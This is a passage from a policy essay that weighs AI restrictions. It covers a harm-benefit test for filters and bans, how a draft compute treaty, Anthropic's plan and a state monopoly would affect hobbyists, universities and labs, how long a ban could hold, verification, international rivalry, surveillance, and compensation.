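targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (effect on those misuses ÷ effect on those uses)

If the value ratio multiplied by the targetedness ratio is more than 1, the harm a restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys. Suppose people use a model a billion times a year, each use is worth $10, and ten criminals each use it to do $100 million of damage. The value ratio is the $1 billion of harm divided by the $10 billion of benefit, or 0.1. A filter that stops 80% of the misuses and wrongly stops 0.5% of the legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 80 divided by 0.5, or 160. The product is 16, because the filter prevents $800 million of harm and blocks $50 million of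 benefit.

A complete ban stops all legitimate uses along with all misuses, so its targetedness ratio is only 1 even if everyone obeys it. It passes the test only when the misuses outweigh the legitimate uses. They easily do for a private atomic bomb, but for the model in the example, the legitimate uses outweigh the misuses by a factor of ten.

If the same model also brings a 1% chance each year that somebody causes $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm rises to about $100 billion a year, and the ban becomes better than no restriction. The filter still has a far better ratio, but it leaves about $20 billion of expected harm, while the ban costs $10 billion of benefit and leaves no harm. A ban can therefore be better than a filter when the possible disaster is large enough. The ratio shows whether a restriction is better than nothing, but not which of two restrictions is better.

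Anderljung and Hazell's test is hard to apply because nobody knows how likely the disaster is. They also define misuse as deliberate, so their test leaves out harm a model does without instructions, which is what Scher and colleagues fear most. That harm could be included in the same calculation, but punishing users wouldn't reduce it, and filtering their requests might not either. This strengthens the case for acting early in the chain.

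### A hobbyist, a university and a laboratory

On the draft treaty's optimistic assumptions about speed, a hobbyist with four H100-equivalent accelerators (AI chips) would need about a month to reach 10²² operations and eight years to reach 10²⁴. A university with 64 would need two days to reach 10²² and six months to reach 10²⁴. A leading laboratory with 100,000 would pass 10²⁴ in under three hours.

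| Holder | Draft treaty's chip and training limits | Anthropic's plan | State monopoly on frontier models and big clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, 4 chips | Keeps them undeclared, but needs approval for a long training run | Not covered | Keeps the chips, may have to delete a model |
| University, 64 chips | Declares them, accepts inspectors, may have to move them | Not covered | Hands them over and applies for time on the state's |
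| Laboratory, 100,000 chips | Keeps them, runs old models, stops frontier training | Keeps everything, but the agency may block a release | Loses its chips and its models |

A chip limit would mostly not affect the hobbyist. But training a small model for five weeks would require American and Chinese inspectors in his house, and he probably wouldn't call them, nor would anyone be likely to notice. If he and four friends linked their machines, they would have 20 chips and would all be breaking the law.

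He has more to fear from a ban on weights. His four chips have about 320 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model with 300 billion weights at one byte each. If he had downloaded such a model last year and the state then took a monopoly on it, he would possess contraband, even though he could never have trained the model himself.

The university would probably object less to the chip limit than to the ban on research. It could still use its cluster for physics or medicine under an inspector's supervision. But a computer scientist who studied more efficient ways to train general-purpose models might have to change subjects and couldn't teach her old one, whereas Anthropic's plan wouldn't restrict her work at all.

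The laboratory does best under Anthropic's plan and would lose its main business under either of the others. Under the treaty, it would still own a hundred thousand chips but could use them only to run models, not to improve them. Under a state monopoly, its engineers might well continue the same work as government contractors. Someone who fears that nobody can control the next model would much prefer the treaty, because a monopoly changes who does the research without necessarily stopping it.

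### How long a ban could hold

Better training methods are the main threat to any limit based on chips or compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds every year. The table uses this rate to show how long someone with 16 H100s, the most a person may keep undeclared under the draft treaty, would need to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations now.

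| Years of further progress | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 200 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 22 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2½ years |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 100 days |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²² | 11 days |

A chip limit alone might therefore work for about five years. After that, officials would have to keep lowering it until it covered ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues say would be morally undesirable even if possible. Progress can also come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 invention behind modern chatbots, was alone worth about two years of normal progress.

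This is why the treaty restricts research, but research is difficult to police. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and eight is half the number anyone could keep undeclared. However, researchers usually need many more chips to check that an idea works at full scale, and inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the code of large training runs. An idea developed in secret would then be hard to use on any declared cluster.

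Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold drop in the operations needed would take at least forty years instead of four. He calls the guess speculative, and progress might slow less than effort, since a few very good researchers may account for much of the progress.

He lists 28 ways to check compliance, from AI systems that review a company's code to undercover operations. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the American financial regulator's scheme, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also lists lie detectors, although he admits that scientists haven't shown them to be reliable.

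Secret data centres are the hardest problem for a ban, and they would be harder to detect if AI systems could do the research. A hidden project today needs skilled people, any of whom might expose it. An automated project would need chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any staff. A ban that relies on whistleblowers is therefore likely to work much better if governments adopt it before AI can do most AI research.

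A ban would also have to take effect before open-weight models catch up with the frontier. Scher puts the open-source community "perhaps several months" behind, and Patel put the gap at about a year. If a leading company trains a model that turns out to be too dangerous to own, a government may have between a few months and a year before people can download a similar one.

### Rivals, benefits and surveillance

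A ban in one country may only let companies elsewhere take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, has called for a British ban, which would presumably gain less time because most of the leading companies could carry on elsewhere. Such a law wouldn't protect Britain from a model built in California, but it could still be worth having as an example to other countries or to prevent misuse at home.

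The answer to this objection is a treaty that includes China, and Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to follow if the two strongest agree. A serious weakness of their draft is that a surprise inspection needs the consent of everyone on the ruling council, which at first means the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each could still spy on the other, and a veto would look very suspicious, but a government that already distrusted its rival might act before learning what was in the building.

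Export controls can also annoy allies. After the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the loss of the models an example of what can happen with "overreliance on certain models", Axios reported. A country that can't count on American AI has a reason to build its own or use open-weight models, and either would make a ban harder to enforce.

Opponents also point to the benefits that people would lose. The draft treaty keeps existing models running and allows specialised research on things like new drugs, so nobody would have to give up a chatbot. But people would lose the better models that companies would have built during a halt that might last decades. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. Most people would agree if they believed the risk was that high. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of AI researchers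 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, which is alarming, but most put it lower. If the majority was right, a patient whom a better model might have cured has a strong complaint against the halt.

The worry about surveillance is weaker for chips than for research. Inspectors could monitor a few thousand data centres without reading anybody's messages, although they could learn commercial secrets, while monitoring researchers involves their private lives. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of researchers would need monitoring, not the whole population, but he warns that bad governments could use the same methods for political repression.

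His earlier paper replies that having no ban would be worse for freedom, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good reply for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it doesn't justify every restriction on what scientists may publish. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons research as secret from the moment of discovery, but the courts have never settled whether this violates free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case.

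### Paying the owners

Nationalising AI would cost far more than establishing the nuclear monopoly did in 1946. Bove reports that investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in a May 2026 funding round. Buying all the leading companies at market prices would therefore cost more than most governments could raise.

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might take chips this way to consolidate them. Their treaty would mostly avoid the expense by letting owners keep their chips. Courts are much less likely to order compensation when the government only restricts how owners use their property. This makes the ban affordable, but it is hard on a company whose chips were worth billions because it could train new models on them. Nozick would probably say that the public should compensate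 the company for part of its loss, since training models was a normal business until the law changed.

A government could reduce the compensation it has to pay by announcing the ban early. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a company with five years' notice could wear out the chips it had and buy fewer new ones. Model weights are different, because an owner could take the payment and secretly keep a copy. Payment would still give the owner less reason to keep one, and the government could pay only if the owner passed an inspection and accepted severe penalties should the model ever turn up again.
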